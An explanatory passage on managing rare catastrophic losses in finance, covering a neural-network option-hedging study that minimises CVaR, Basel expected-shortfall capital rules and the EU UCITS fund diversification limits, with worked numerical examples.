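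An option seller can reduce risk by *hedging*, which means trading the underlying asset so that its gains offset losses on the option. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks to do this in a simulated market. The option pays out if a stock that starts at 100 is above 140 after 63 trading days. The price usually moves gradually, but about once in ten years it jumps, typically by about half.

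The researchers trained the networks to minimise CVaR at 99.9 per cent. The worst 0.1 per cent of the 100,000 simulated price paths is only 100 paths. One network estimated CVaR directly from those 100, while the other used extreme value theory, fitting a curve to a larger set of bad outcomes. The table shows losses after hedging, so negative numbers are profits.

| Test | Measure | Direct estimate | Extreme value theory |
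|---|---|---|---|
| All price paths | Average loss | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All price paths | Loss exceeded in 5% of cases | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Paths with the largest 0.1% of option payouts | Average loss | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Paths with the largest 0.1% of option payouts | Loss exceeded in 5% of cases | 49.22 | 35.46 |

The second network lost 43 per cent less on the paths with the largest payouts, but its average result was the same. A difference of 7.46 on one path in a thousand changes the average by less than 0.01, so comparing averages would not have revealed it. The advantage on extreme paths remained when the researchers trained the networks on between 50,000 and 400,000 paths.

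This doesn't show that the second network had a lower CVaR. The test selected paths by the size of the option payout, and a network can also lose heavily on other paths, for example by holding too much stock when the price falls. In a comparison of training runs, the two approaches reached similar CVaR after about 20 rounds. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk.

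The study also doesn't measure how much a constraint reduces reward, because it used CVaR as the objective, not as a constraint on another reward. It does suggest that a better estimate of the tail can improve protection against a specific rare event without lowering average profit. However, the jumps came from a fixed formula, and a real seller would not know how often they happen or how large they are.

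### What current rules limit

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Since 1998, as Basak and Shapiro note, large banks have been able to use VaR to calculate the capital they need for market risk. The Committee's revised standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), replaces VaR at 99 per cent with expected shortfall (CVaR) at 97.5 per cent for banks that use their own models. The Committee set January 2023 as the starting date, but Canada and Japan began applying the standard in 2024, and the European Commission postponed it in the EU to January 1, 2027.

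The change matters for the trading desk in the three-action example. Both measures use a basic period of ten days, over which the aggressive position has a 0.996 per cent chance of the event. If the event costs 5,000 and ordinary profits are left out, the position's VaR at 99 per cent is zero, because the event's probability is just under 1 per cent. Its expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent is about 2,000, compared with 200 for the cautious position.

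However, the bank can still take the aggressive position if it holds more capital, so the rule works like a penalty until the bank runs out of capital. Suppose the bank must hold one and a half times the expected shortfall, and capital costs it 10 per cent a year. Capital for the aggressive position then costs about 1.1 a day more than for the cautious one, but the position earns 2 a day more, so a bank that ignored the harm of the event would still choose it.

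The accuracy of expected shortfall also depends on the bank's model. The standard requires banks to calculate it from a period of severe market stress, but the result may still omit kinds of loss that did not occur in that period. The measure also covers only the bank's own losses, not the harm its failure would do to other banks or taxpayers.

EU insurers face a similar capital requirement, which Lelong and colleagues compare to a limit on tail losses. But the requirement uses VaR, at 99.5 per cent over one year, so it has the weakness that Basak and Shapiro's investor exploits.

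The EU's UCITS rules limit what investment funds sold to the public may hold. *Multi-objective Portfolio Optimization Via Gradient Descent* (Oliva, Ventura and Lago-Fernández, 2025) uses a simplified version of these rules. No single asset may exceed 10 per cent of the fund, and the assets that each exceed 5 per cent may not total more than 40 per cent. A fund that follows both rules must hold at least 16 assets, for example four at 10 per cent and twelve at 5 per cent.

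These limits apply to the fund's actions, so anyone who knows the holdings can check them without estimating a probability. They also keep the loss from the collapse of any one asset to about 10 per cent of the fund. But they don't prevent the fund from holding assets that are likely to fall together. All 16 assets could be bank shares, and if a banking crisis halved their prices, the fund would lose half its value without breaking either rule.

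The 40 per cent rule also makes it harder to find the best portfolio, because the average of two permitted portfolios can break the rule. Suppose two funds hold the same 16 assets, with four at 10 per cent and the rest at 5, but choose a different four for the larger holdings. An equal mixture of the two has eight assets at 7.5 per cent, which total 60 per cent. Oliva and colleagues note that the standard solvers they tried can't find an exact solution under this rule. They use penalties instead, so a fund that adopts their method should check the final holdings against both limits.
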